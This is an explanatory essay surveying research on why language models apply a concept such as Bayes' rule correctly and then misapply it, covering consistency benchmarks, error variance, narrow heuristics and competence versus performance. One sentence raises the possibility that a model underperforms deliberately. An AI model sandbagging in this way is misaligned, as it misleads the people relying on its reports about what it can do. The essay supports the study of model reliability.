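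The researchers measure how badly the answers conflict by treating each one as an arrow between two items and looking for an order in which as many arrows as possible point forwards. They then count the arrows that point backwards. A list of 20 items gives 380 answers, since the model compares each pair in both directions. The score is the number of backward arrows divided by 190, half the number of answers. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 14.7% on a list of works of art, which means that 28 of its 380 answers, about 7%, pointed backwards. DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.7% on the same list and 1.1% on a list of recent events, where only two answers pointed backwards. Finding the best order exactly is too hard, so the researchers use an approximation that can overstate the inconsistency somewhat.

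Small models did far worse, and some of their failures depended on a detail of notation. Llama-3-8B scored 25.5% when it compared cities from north to south and 82.2% when it compared them from east to west, where a higher score means less consistent answers. Lin and colleagues trace many of the east-west errors to minus signs, as in comparing longitudes of −82° and −91°. A model that always took −91° to be further east would have scored zero, because its answers would have consistently described a mirror image of the country. Llama's high score shows that it wasn't following any one rule about longitude, even a wrong one. It may have switched between rules or favoured the same answer whichever city came first in the question.

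In a different task, the models received ten facts about a family of eleven people and had to work out all the other relationships. DeepSeek-R1 had an error rate of 9.8%, and at one point concluded that the same person was one relative's great-grandfather and another's grandmother. o4-mini's error rate was 2.0%. These results show that a model's answers can each be plausible even when they can't all be true, which Humanity's First Exam can't show. The models, which date from 2024 and 2025, differed widely on the cities. GPT-4o's answers there didn't conflict at all, while Qwen3-235B, one of the larger models in the study, scored about 75% in both directions.

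*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models act on their own estimates. The researchers took open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and asked each model for the probability that an event would happen. They then showed the model the market's probability and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and the market implies 50%, the model should bet on the event, because a ticket that costs 50 cents and pays a dollar if the event happens is worth 70 cents by the model's own estimate.

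Across seven models and several ways of setting up the task, the models bet on the side their own probabilities favoured at most 79% of the time. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were inconsistent more often than not. Most of the models could bet correctly on artificial cases such as a fair coin, so they had the rule but failed to apply it to their own forecasts, which is similar to the clinic's problem. The failures were also systematic. When the researchers changed the payoff that a model was supposed to maximise, the directions of its bets stayed much the same, with a correlation of 85% to 90%.

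Even if a forecaster sensibly revises her estimate toward the market price, she has no reason to bet against the event. After a partial revision, say from 70% to 60%, she would still bet on it, and after a complete one she would have no reason to bet at all. A more serious doubt is whether the researchers identified the beliefs the model uses when it bets. They either asked for a probability or measured how likely the model was to answer "T" instead of "F", and there is no agreed way to tell which of these estimates, if either, the model relies on.

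Pal and colleagues also tested Bayes' rule. They obtained models' probabilities that a patient had diabetes, first from part of the patient's record and then from the whole record. They also asked how likely the new information would be for a patient with diabetes and for one without. Bayes' rule determines what the second probability should be, given the first probability and these two likelihoods. Llama 3.1 8B came closest but was still off by about 24 percentage points. For most of the models, the second probability predicted the diagnosis less well than the first.

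The models had to answer with a single character, so they had no room to write out their reasoning. A model that writes out the calculation may do much better, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model can apply Bayes' rule step by step. It does suggest that a model's quick judgements need not follow a rule that it could apply in writing, and a long report contains many quick judgements between its calculations.

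### What has changed, and what carries over to a single answer

The 40% failure rate of 2025 and the 14% of families on which the best models of 2026 made errors measure different things, so the difference between them can't be read as progress. The 2025 figure is the share of wrong answers on questions about literature, game theory and psychology. The 2026 figure is the share of families with any error in sixteen answers, on questions that were chosen because models had failed them.

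Comparisons within a single study are safer. In the paraphrase tests, larger Qwen models gave more consistent answers than smaller ones, and reasoning at length helped. But in the ordering tests, the larger of two Qwen models was less consistent about the cities than the smaller one. The best models now almost always have the ability to answer elementary questions, as their perfect scores on family pass@4 show, but they don't always use it. In Humanity's First Exam, the gap between having the ability and using it every time was 7.6 percentage points for the best of the 18 models and 80.1 for the worst. On visual tasks, more reasoning does comparatively little to close this gap.

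It is less clear whether these rates apply to a single long answer. Each prompt in Humanity's First Exam starts afresh, whereas in the clinic's report the model could use its working for test A as a pattern for test B. If models make good use of such patterns, tests with separate prompts overstate how often local inconsistency occurs. But each exam prompt also isolates one skill. In a report, the model has to apply the rule while doing other work, such as keeping to a format and drafting recommendations, which could make slips more common.

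Some evidence suggests that having its earlier text in the input doesn't guarantee that a model will be consistent. In the physics solution with two different values for the Choi rank, the first value was in the model's input when it computed the second. In the diabetes experiment, the new evidence came in a second turn of the same conversation, so the model's first answer was still in its input, although that answer was only one letter, with no reasoning to copy.

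Faghih and colleagues come a little closer to the question by having models write several paraphrases of a factual question before answering it in the same output. The share of correct answers rose for six of seven models. For GPT-3.5, it rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but the share of wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, mostly because the model declined to answer less often. The model's own paraphrases clearly affected its answers, but a paraphrase is not a solved example, so these results don't show whether using a concept correctly makes the next use more likely to be correct.

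Copying could also reduce inconsistency without reducing error. Suppose the model had got test A wrong by reporting its sensitivity, 90%, and had then copied that method for test B. The report would contain two wrong answers instead of one, but no local inconsistencies.

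## Why would a model misapply a concept it has just applied correctly?

The error on test B may have come from chance in the model's random sampling. Something about test B's figures may have triggered a wrong procedure, or the earlier text may have led the model to make the error. Or the model may have a wrong version of Bayes' rule that happened to give the right answer for test A. These explanations predict errors in different places, so researchers could test them against one another. So far they have mostly studied arithmetic, trivia and exam questions, and applying those findings to the parallel parts of a report takes some inference.

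### Chance

Suppose the model has just finished test A. It gives a 90% probability to words that begin another count of 1,000 patients, and 10% to words that lead straight to an answer, such as "A positive result on test B means". In one report out of ten, it then has to produce a number without any working, even if test B is not difficult. If chance alone explains the error, the model should get test A wrong as often as test B, and the error should usually disappear when the model writes the passage again.

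A setting called *temperature* controls how often the software draws less likely tokens, and at zero it should always take the most likely one. *Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models in Automated Bug Injection* (2025) reports that GPT-4's answers still varied at zero when it was asked to repair twenty faulty programs nine times at each of three temperatures.

To find out how much of a model's error is unrepeatable in this way, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put the same questions to models at least 30 times each. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. It splits error into two parts:

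error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how widely the separate answers scatter around that average. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*:

error-incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

It is 0 if the model makes the same error every time and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction at all. Suppose the clinic's model writes 27.9% for test B in four runs out of five and 95% in the fifth. Its average answer is 41.3%, which is 13.4 points too high, so bias² is about 180. The variance is about 720, and error-incoherence is 720 ÷ 900, or 0.8. With only two possible answers, the ratio always equals one minus the error rate, so a model that wrote 95% in nineteen runs out of twenty would score 0.05. (For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues collected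 probabilities for all the options and replaced squared distance with a measure suited to probabilities. They report similar results with other versions.)

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Models also reason longer on harder questions, which could explain this, so the researchers split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer answers were still more incoherent, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones. This doesn't quite show that length causes incoherence, because some questions may allow a long argument for any of several options. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning budgets, incoherence fell slightly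 for every model except Sonnet 4.

The results on model size are mixed. In Qwen3 models, errors on easy questions became less incoherent with size, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose, and that trend is noisy. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objects that incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most of the experiments. In Google's Gemma 3 models, for instance, it fell on four of five groups of questions. Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between size and incoherence inconsistent in their revised summary. RobertM also points out that a model with tiny variance and even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent while making almost no errors, because incoherence measures the share of error that comes from variance.

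The gap is bigger for local inconsistency, because Hägele and colleagues compared separate runs, whereas the clinic's staff have two passages from one run. In a reply under RobertM's post, one of the researchers lists "in-context error consistency", or whether errors within a single transcript go together, among the things they did not study. Some of the variance they measured may also reflect the surrounding text rather than luck, because each run on the science and general-knowledge questions had different example questions in the prompt.

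### Narrow procedures

A model may apply Bayes' rule through many narrow procedures rather than a single general one. Each would respond to particular numbers, words or layouts, and together they would cover most cases. Test A could then trigger a procedure that works, and test B one that doesn't. The error would occur with test B wherever it appeared in the report, and would recur in most rewrites.

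*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports errors of this kind. The researchers made about 100,000 versions of each of nine school maths problems by changing the names and numbers. Three small models answered the versions repeatedly, and the researchers counted a failure when the majority vote was wrong. In one problem, a juggler has 168 balls, half of them are golf balls, and 2/7 of the golf balls are blue. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, set to low reasoning effort, correctly took half of 168 and got 84. It then wrote that 2/7 of 84 is 12 instead of 24. Versions with the fraction 2/7 accounted for about 82% of its failures on this problem, and other fractions rarely caused any.

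That answer is itself a local inconsistency, since the model takes a fraction of a number correctly and then incorrectly within two lines. The other models had different triggers. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite kept getting 35 × 43 wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could solve problems about mixing sugar and water, but when the water's share in the ratio was 1, it began converting cups into teaspoons, which the problem didn't call for. That value accounted for 86% of its failures on the problem.

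Majority voting filters out one-off errors, so the models' errors would look less systematic to someone who asks once than these percentages suggest. Kim and colleagues also left out problems on which a model hardly ever failed. They still show that two versions of a problem can look equally easy but have very different failure rates, as in the clinic's case with tests A and B.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for an explanation inside the models. They studied how Llama 3 8B and three other models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To find the parts that mattered, they replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different sum and checked how the probabilities of the two answers changed. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of them, did most of the work. (A neuron is a small unit that passes on a single number.)

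The researchers could match 91% of these neurons to a recognisable pattern. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes numbers in that range more likely. Others respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. No single neuron calculates the answer, but enough of them make 158 more likely that the model gives it as the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fitted it dropped by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy dropped less on problems that didn't fit.

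They also compared 50 sums the model got right with 50 it got wrong. The wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, the opposite of what the researchers had expected, but those neurons gave slightly less support to the correct answer. Someone reading the model's output would not see such a small shortfall.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's 2025 study of a Claude model, describes a component that responds when two numbers being added end in 6 and 9, and promotes answers that end in 5. It is active both for 36 + 59 and when the model works out the year of a citation or fills in a spreadsheet. So a procedure can handle a narrow set of numbers and still work in many settings. An error from such a procedure might persist however the question is reworded, but disappear when one digit changes.

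Other procedures depend on what came before. Bhatia's 15-puzzle model correctly ended the game after solving a scrambled board, but it played on when given the same finished board as its starting position. Its million training boards were only about 0.00001% of the possible ones, so it was solving new boards with a general procedure rather than memorised solutions. Yet that procedure didn't include the simple rule of stopping whenever the tiles are in order. The model stopped correctly only after a long series of moves, which is where the finished board appeared in its training data.

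A cue can even override a rule that the model has just stated. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) describes an AI agent playing poker. The agent had to estimate its *equity*, roughly its chance of winning the pot, and compare it with the *pot odds*, the chance it would need to break even. The rule it restated was to raise when its equity exceeded the pot odds by more than 0.05. In one hand it wrote an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167, which clearly calls for a raise, but then judged its hand to be of "marginal strength" and didn't raise. Such phrases consistently pushed it towards caution. Random errors would have included some reckless ones too, so chance is a poor explanation. The agent also misjudged equity itself, with estimates within 0.15 of the simulated value in only about 69% of decisions. A second model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, had a different mix of errors.

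Most of this evidence comes from small or older models, and the work on neurons concerns sums that a model answers in one step. Nobody has shown that a written application of Bayes' rule, which has many steps, relies on a similar patchwork. Many of the cruder triggers may also no longer affect the best current models. After using Anthropic's newest model, Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that its unevenness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". The elementary questions in Humanity's First Exam show that some simple errors remain, but collecting those questions took a deliberate search.

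### The text already written

The model had more text in its input at test B than at test A, and it had written some of that text itself. Either difference could have affected its answer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the two effects with a very easy task. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total.

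Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would have about a 50% chance of completing 69 turns without an error. But accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, even though the researchers judged each addition separately and didn't penalise a model for starting from a wrong total.

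To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers. Even when the whole history was correct, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Distance from the last correct use can't explain that drop, because in a correct history the previous turn is always a correct use. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as they added more errors to the history, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 lost almost no accuracy over a long, correct history but still did worse after errors.

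Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from training models to write a likely continuation, since text full of errors is likely to continue with more of them. By the same logic, a correct calculation for test A should make a correct one for test B more likely, so self-conditioning doesn't explain the clinic's report well. It would better explain a report that is right about three tests, wrong about the fourth and then wrong about most of the rest, though the first error would still need another cause. Length isn't a promising explanation either, since the clinic's two passages are only a few lines apart rather than, say, 35 pages.

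Models that reason before answering may escape much of this. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. A separate test measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn and still get the total right at least 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. GPT-5 managed 2,176, which would mean about 99.99% accuracy per addition if errors were independent. Repeating one simple operation is evidently not hard in itself for such models.

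The thinking models' immunity to earlier errors may not extend to errors within one answer, though. They reasoned afresh each turn, without their earlier reasoning in the input, and didn't refer back to their previous answers. A model writing the conclusion of a report has to refer back to what it wrote earlier. For models that don't reason first, deleting the earlier turns helped, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

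### A wrong rule that sometimes works

A model can also use the same wrong rule throughout and be right in one place by coincidence. Suppose it always divides the sensitivity by the sum of the sensitivity and the false-positive rate, and so ignores how common the disease is. Suppose also that the clinic's report starts with the specialist's referred patients, half of whom are sick, and then turns to ordinary screening patients, of whom 2% are. Both groups take test B:

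| | Referred patients | Screening patients |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 50% | 2% |
| Wrong rule: 95 ÷ (95 + 5) | 95% | 95% |
| Correct answer | 95% | 27.9% |

The wrong rule gives exactly the right answer when half the patients are sick, because the prevalence then cancels out of Bayes' formula. A reader who checked only the first group would see a correct number and might assume the model had used the correct method. The wrong rule would have given 91% for test A, so it can explain the original report only if the model copied the 9.2% from its training data.

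The best evidence that models make stable errors comes from factual questions. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had answered wrongly and sampled 15 more answers to each. They called an error *self-consistent* if all 15 answers meant the same as the original. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common as the models got bigger, while other errors became much rarer. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a growing share of the total, which agrees with what Hägele and colleagues found on easy questions.

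Tan and colleagues suggest that some of these errors may come from common misconceptions in the training data, but leave the cause open. If misconceptions were the main source, different models should often make the same errors. Yet Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Repeating a question also can't distinguish a misconception from a narrow trigger, because a narrow trigger can cause the same error each time, as with gpt-oss-20b's trouble with 2/7, which recurs on every rewrite. To count as a misconception, an error has to appear across different questions that call for the same concept.

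A model might also underperform deliberately, though an isolated error gives no particular reason to think so.

### How to tell the causes apart

The clinic's staff could change one thing at a time and see what happens to the error. These are the results to expect if a single cause is at work:

| Change | Chance | Narrow procedure | Text already written | Misconception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite only the passage on test B, many times | Error is usually gone | Error usually returns | Error often returns | Error nearly always returns |
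| Put test B before test A | Either test may fail, at the same low rate | Error stays with test B | Error moves to the later test or disappears | Error stays with test B |
| Change the figures or wording for test B | Error rate stays the same | Error may disappear | Error rate stays the same | Error returns wherever the wrong rule gives a wrong answer |
| Ask about test B alone, in a new conversation | Error is usually gone | Error usually returns | Error is usually gone | Error nearly always returns |

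The most direct test for chance is to have the model rewrite only the faulty passage. The staff would keep the report up to the end of test A and have the model continue from there, say 20 times. If it wrote the wrong figure, 95%, every time, they could be 95% confident that its error rate at that point was above 86%. If it never did, they could be equally confident that the rate was below 14%. They shouldn't count the original error, because it is why they chose the passage. Averaging several answers helps only with chance errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to each question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias didn't change.

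The result depends on where the staff cut the text before rerunning it. If they keep the words "A positive result on test B means", every rerun starts after the model has skipped the working, so the error will look more systematic than it is. A similar problem arises with models that reason first, since the wrong number may come from the hidden reasoning. The staff would then have to rerun the reasoning as well, and many chatbots don't let users restart an answer halfway through.

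If the staff choose new figures well, they can learn which error the model made as well as whether it returns. For test B, ignoring prevalence gives 95%, and so does copying the sensitivity or the share of healthy patients who test negative. With a test that has 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate, for a disease that 2% of patients have, each error would give a different answer. Copying the sensitivity gives 80%, copying the share of healthy patients who test negative gives 90%, and ignoring prevalence gives 89%. The correct answer is 14%.

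In practice the causes probably combine. A trigger might raise the chance of an error from 1% to 30%, and whether the error appears in a given report would then depend on the draw. GPT-6.2 Astra's errors on Humanity's First Exam seem to fit this pattern, because they clustered in a few families of questions but did not occur every time within them. The staff therefore have to compare error rates before and after each change. If the error on test B had a 10% chance of occurring, it would be absent nine times in ten even after a change that had no effect, so someone who rewords the question once and gets 27.9% has learned almost nothing about whether the wording caused the error.

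## What can be inferred from a correct use, and from an error beside it?

An examiner who watched a medical student work out the 9.2% for test A would probably conclude that she knew Bayes' rule and move on. The clinic's staff may want to conclude the same about the model, but when they reach the 95% for test B, they have to decide whether that error overturns the conclusion. Both judgments depend on assumptions about how a person or model can get a concept wrong.

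### Why a few questions can test a person

Nobody can test a student on every possible question about a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that examiners don't need to, because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, structured ways. An examiner can choose questions that expose each of those misunderstandings, and a student who answers all of them correctly must understand the concept.

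The researchers state this formally. Let X be the set of all pieces of text that bear on a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An *interpretation* is a function f that assigns 1 to each text that someone with that interpretation would accept as valid, and 0 to the others. One interpretation, f*, is correct. The set F_h contains every interpretation that a person might hold, so all its members except f* are human misunderstandings. A *keystone* is a minimal set of texts S with this property:

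if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

In other words, a person who judges every text in the keystone correctly must have the correct interpretation.

Suppose that doctors only ever use three methods to work out what a positive result means:

| | Correct rule | Report the sensitivity | Ignore prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 9.2% | 90% | 91% |
| Test B, screening patients | 27.9% | 95% | 95% |
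| Test B, referred patients, half of them sick | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Test A is then enough on its own to distinguish the correct rule from the other methods, because only the correct rule gives 9.2%. Test B with screening patients would work equally well. The question about referred patients can't distinguish the methods, since all three give the right answer.

To extend the argument to language models, Mancoridis and colleagues define F_l as the set of interpretations that a model might have. Their result is that keystones are valid tests for models if F_l = F_h, which means that models can misunderstand a concept in exactly the ways people can. A model that gets the whole keystone right without having the correct interpretation has what they call potemkin understanding. (The high failure rates they found after correct definitions are their evidence that this happens.)

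The argument would hold without equality, as long as every misunderstanding a model could have were also a human one. But a single interpretation that humans don't share can invalidate a keystone. If a model can recall 9.2% from a textbook exercise and has no method for other figures, test A no longer shows that it has the rule. A model whose procedure works for most numbers but fails for a few would also pass test A. The staff could add questions to rule out such cases, but the list of possible narrow procedures may be very long, so the keystone might need many more questions.

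A weaker inference requires no assumption about understanding. If a model gets 95% of a random sample of questions right, it should get about 95% of another random sample from the same source right. The staff could therefore use the model's record on the clinic's past screening tests to predict its record on similar ones, but not to predict how well it would explain the results to patients, which is a different kind of task.

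The keystone argument also works less well for occasional errors, because its definition suits a stable misconception much better. An interpretation is a fixed function, so it gives the same verdict on the same text every time. If the model writes 27.9% in four runs out of five and 95% in the fifth, no single interpretation describes it. Mancoridis and colleagues found a similar inconsistency when models rejected their own examples.

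People don't fit the definition perfectly either. Mancoridis and colleagues hold that anyone who passes a keystone must be able to use the concept, and they treat a clear definition as a common keystone. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) cites earlier research in which people who could explain how to tell odd numbers from even ones often mistook 798 for an odd number. Taken literally, the definition of potemkin understanding would apply to these people. It seems more sensible to say that they know the rule and sometimes fail to apply it. Anyone who says this about people needs a reason not to say the same about a model.

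### What one success and one failure are worth

Bayes' rule can help here too, since the staff want to know how far a piece of evidence should change a probability. Suppose that an agent either has a concept and uses it correctly 98% of the time, or lacks it and is right 10% of the time by luck. Before seeing any output, the staff think the two equally likely. After one correct use, the chance that the agent has the concept is

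(0.5 × 0.98) ÷ (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 91%

If they then find an error, they have to multiply in the chance of an error, which is 2% for an agent with the concept and 90% for one without it:

(0.98 × 0.02) ÷ (0.98 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.90) = 18%

The error outweighs the correct use, whichever comes first, because an agent that has the concept so rarely makes errors. A correct use is 9.8 times as likely from an agent that has the concept as from one that lacks it, but an error is 45 times as likely from an agent that lacks it as from one that has it.

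The 18% depends heavily on the starting assumptions. If an agent with the concept were right 90% of the time instead of 98%, the success and the failure would cancel out, leaving the staff at 50%. If the staff had started out 99% sure that the agent had the concept, they would still be 96% sure after the error. For current models and elementary concepts, 99% is probably a better starting point than 50%. The five best models on Humanity's First Exam could solve every family of questions within four attempts.

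Now suppose the staff know that the agent has the concept and slips 10% of the time, independently on each use. The chance that its next use is correct is 90% whatever the report shows, because the result of one use carries no information about the next. A reader would then be wrong to gain confidence from test A or lose it after the error on test B.

In practice the staff would rarely know the rate, and a standard way to describe their uncertainty about it is a *Beta distribution*. This has two parameters, a and b, and an average of a ÷ (a + b). Each success adds one to a, and each failure adds one to b. If the staff start with Beta(9,1), their expected rate is 9 ÷ 10, or 90%, and they are about as sure of it as if they had already seen ten observations. One success and one failure change the distribution to Beta(10,2), which lowers the expected rate to 10 ÷ 12, or 83%. If they had started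 with a record of 9,000 successes and 1,000 failures, the same two observations would have lowered it only to 89.99%.

These are the chances that the next use is correct under each set of assumptions:

| Assumption about the agent | Before any evidence | After a correct use | After a correct use and an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the concept (98% right) or lacks it (10% right), at even odds | 54% | 90% | 26% |
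| Slips at a known, independent rate of 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Slips at an uncertain rate, Beta(9,1) | 90% | 91% | 83% |

After test A alone, the three forecasts are almost the same. After test B, they range from 26% to 90%, although the staff have read the same report in each case. Most of the disagreement about what an error shows is a disagreement about which row applies. (How far people's trust really moves is a separate question.)

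Even in the most favorable row, where each use is right 90% of the time, a long report is likely to contain an error. The chance that twenty uses are all right is 0.9^20, or about 12%, and the average number of errors is two. Finding one error among twenty uses is therefore not unusual. If a reader checks two uses and finds both correct, the chance that the other eighteen are all correct is still only 15%.

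For a 90% chance that all twenty are right, the model would need to be right on about 99.5% of uses. To establish that rate with 95% confidence, someone would have to check about 600 independent uses and find no errors, whereas test A provides only one success.

### Did the model ever have the concept?

One view is that the error on test B shows the model never had the concept. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, a 2023 paper about how to test what models know, quotes the linguist Roni Katzir as saying that when language models fail, "it is their competence that is at fault".

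This is appealing because a model doesn't get tired or bored, and it had the working for test A available when it reached test B, so nothing seems to excuse the error.

But some failures have a cause other than lacking the concept. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a test of whether a model can tell that someone holds a false belief. A model without chatbot training may be unable to answer in the required format, yet give a higher probability to the right completion than to the wrong one. The view that such errors show a model lacks the concept is also too strict, because by the same standard people who mistake 798 for an odd number lack the concept of evenness. Chess engines that can beat any human player also misjudge some positions that are equivalent to ones they judge correctly, and these errors don't show that they can't play chess.

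The opposite view is that the error was a failure of performance and leaves the model's competence intact. Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* defines competence as a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance as the use of that language in concrete situations. Chomsky describes an ideal speaker with no lapses of memory or attention. He sets aside errors in applying knowledge, whether "random or characteristic", so even a regular error needn't count against competence. He also warns that speakers can be wrong about what they know. People can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules, which is another reason not to treat the quality of a definition as proof that competence is present or missing.

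*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) points out that inferring competence from performance can fail in both directions. A student who cheats can do well without competence, and a knowledgeable student with exam nerves can do badly. Psychologists who study people allow for both cases, but according to the paper, researchers who study language models use the distinction almost exclusively to discount successes. Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence* reports what the roboticist Rodney Brooks considers a good reason for caution about successes. We can assume that a person who does something intellectually demanding can do many other demanding things, but he holds that we can't assume this of a machine.

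Defending a model's competence this way could excuse any failure. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, proposes identifying the obstacle that supposedly hid the competence, removing it or giving both sides the same obstacle, and seeing whether the difference remains. Infants, for example, drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But when psychologists removed the need for motor control by simply showing them objects, the infants stared longer at those that seemed to float than at those resting on a surface, which showed that they already had the knowledge. Chimpanzees have the wrong vocal tract for spoken English, so a chimpanzee named Nim was taught sign language instead. He picked up some words but never the syntax, so the vocal tract was not the whole explanation for chimpanzees' failure to learn language.

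Firestone finds both outcomes among image classifiers. Some classifiers labelled a pattern of meaningless noise a crossword puzzle, but they had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from such labels too, they agreed with the classifiers more often than chance would predict. In another case, nine neural networks were at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, a task that people find trivial. The networks and people had the same two answers to choose from, and poor visual acuity couldn't explain the result, so Firestone treats this difference as deep. These classifiers date from before 2020, but the method applies just as well to the clinic's report.

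The staff could excuse the error on test B only if they found an obstacle that was present there and absent on test A. The missing calculation is an obvious candidate. They could ask the model to write out the count of 1,000 patients for test B and for a dozen similar tests. If it then got them all right, it probably had the rule and failed to use it. If it wrote out the count and still answered 95%, the excuse would be much weaker.

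An unlucky draw in sampling could also keep a model from showing its competence. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* suggests that, if the distinction between competence and performance applies to models at all, the natural place to look for competence is the probabilities they assign to text, and their responses to prompts are performance. On that proposal, a model that gave the correct calculation a 90% probability but drew something else would have the competence. Bhatia's puzzle model, which gave its wrong first moves a probability above 97%, would lack it, at least for those boards. But if a model can have competence for one board and lack it for another, the staff can no longer use its competence on test A to predict how it will do on test B.

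Researchers can also look for competence inside the model. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) reports that models' internal states showed more linguistic competence than their answers did. Training models to follow instructions improved the answers without changing the competence much. So a bad answer may well hide real knowledge. It's less clear how useful that knowledge is to a doctor reading the report, who sees only the answers, because a model can contain information without being able to use it on demand.

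That suggests that ability and reliability are separate, and that trust requires reliability. If a doctor repeats the model's error and tells a patient that she almost certainly has the disease, it doesn't help her that the model could have answered correctly. The staff can ask how often the model will apply Bayes' rule correctly in reports like this one without settling whether it "really" has the rule.

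They still can't entirely ignore the cause of the error, because it determines which errors to expect next and what would prevent them. GPT-6.2 Astra's errors on Humanity's First Exam are evidence against both of the simpler views. The errors clustered in a few families of questions, which wouldn't happen if they were independent slips at a constant rate. But the model still answered most questions in those families correctly, so it probably at least partly understood them. Reliability is the right thing to measure, but a single average doesn't describe it well.

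### People slip too

Someone may object that people also apply a concept correctly and then misapply it all the time, and we trust them anyway. Research on slips supports the claim that people often make such errors. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defines a slip as an action the person didn't intend, and examines about 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from Norman's own collection. In one example, a man means to stop at the fish store on the way home from work. The route is almost the same as his usual one, and if the plan to turn off isn't active enough at the right moment, he arrives home without fish. Norman calls this a capture error, in which a more familiar sequence of actions takes over from a similar one.

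Nobody would conclude that the man didn't know where the fish store was. Norman doesn't count errors of problem-solving and decision-making as slips, and *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* similarly separates slips from mistakes. A slip, unlike a mistake, doesn't call the person's knowledge into question. The 95% answer looks rather like a capture error, in which a common wrong answer replaces a less common calculation. But this resemblance supports the view that the model has the skill only if the model had the equivalent of an intention to do the calculation.

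Programmers make errors that look even more like the clinic's. They often need several nearly identical lines in a row, so they copy one and change the details. One online game framework contained three such lines, meant to add another object's x, y and z coordinates to the program's own. The lines for x and y were right, but the line for z added y again. Anyone reading the code would assume that the programmer understood coordinates and had failed to change a letter.

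These errors tend to come at the end, a pattern called the *last line effect*. A code checker and manual inspection found 263 faulty sets of near-identical lines or statements in 219 open-source projects. The error was in the last line in 74% of the sets that ran over several lines, and in the last statement in 90% of those within a single line. The last item is no harder to write than the others, so the errors probably occur because the programmer's attention has already moved on. One programmer described this in an interview.

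The size of the effect depends partly on how errors are counted. If a line tests the same variable twice by mistake, either half could be the wrong one, but the error is usually counted in the later half. This may explain why the last statement was at fault in 71 of 72 pairs. The figures cover only sets that contain an error, so they don't show how often programmers get the last line wrong. They do show that several correct uses in a row don't guarantee the next one, even when the person certainly has the concept.

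It is less clear whether models have a last line effect. Test B came last in the clinic's report, but a report with only two tests is not evidence of one. Some models did get worse at later turns in the running-total task of Sinha and colleagues, but only after many turns. A model also has no next job for its attention to drift towards.

Not all inconsistent human errors are slips, however. Studdiford and Lupyan gave 142 people short descriptions of everyday situations and asked them to choose the more likely of two endings. They were right only 71% of the time, and details that shouldn't have mattered strongly affected their answers. When coffee was on the table and someone turned on the stove, 79% of people said that the coffee would get colder, but when the coffee was replaced with stew, fewer than 1% said that the stew would get colder.

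The researchers tested whether these were lapses of attention by showing a second group of 70 people some of the questions twice in one session. Those who got a question wrong the first time had almost four times the odds of getting it wrong again, and the correlation between first and second attempts was 0.60. Some participants defended their wrong answers. People may have looked more consistent because they remembered their earlier answers. Some of the "errors" are also debatable, since a reader who hears about stew and a stove may reasonably assume that someone is cooking the stew. But the errors were too regular to be mostly random slips, and look more like the result of narrow procedures such as those researchers have found in models.

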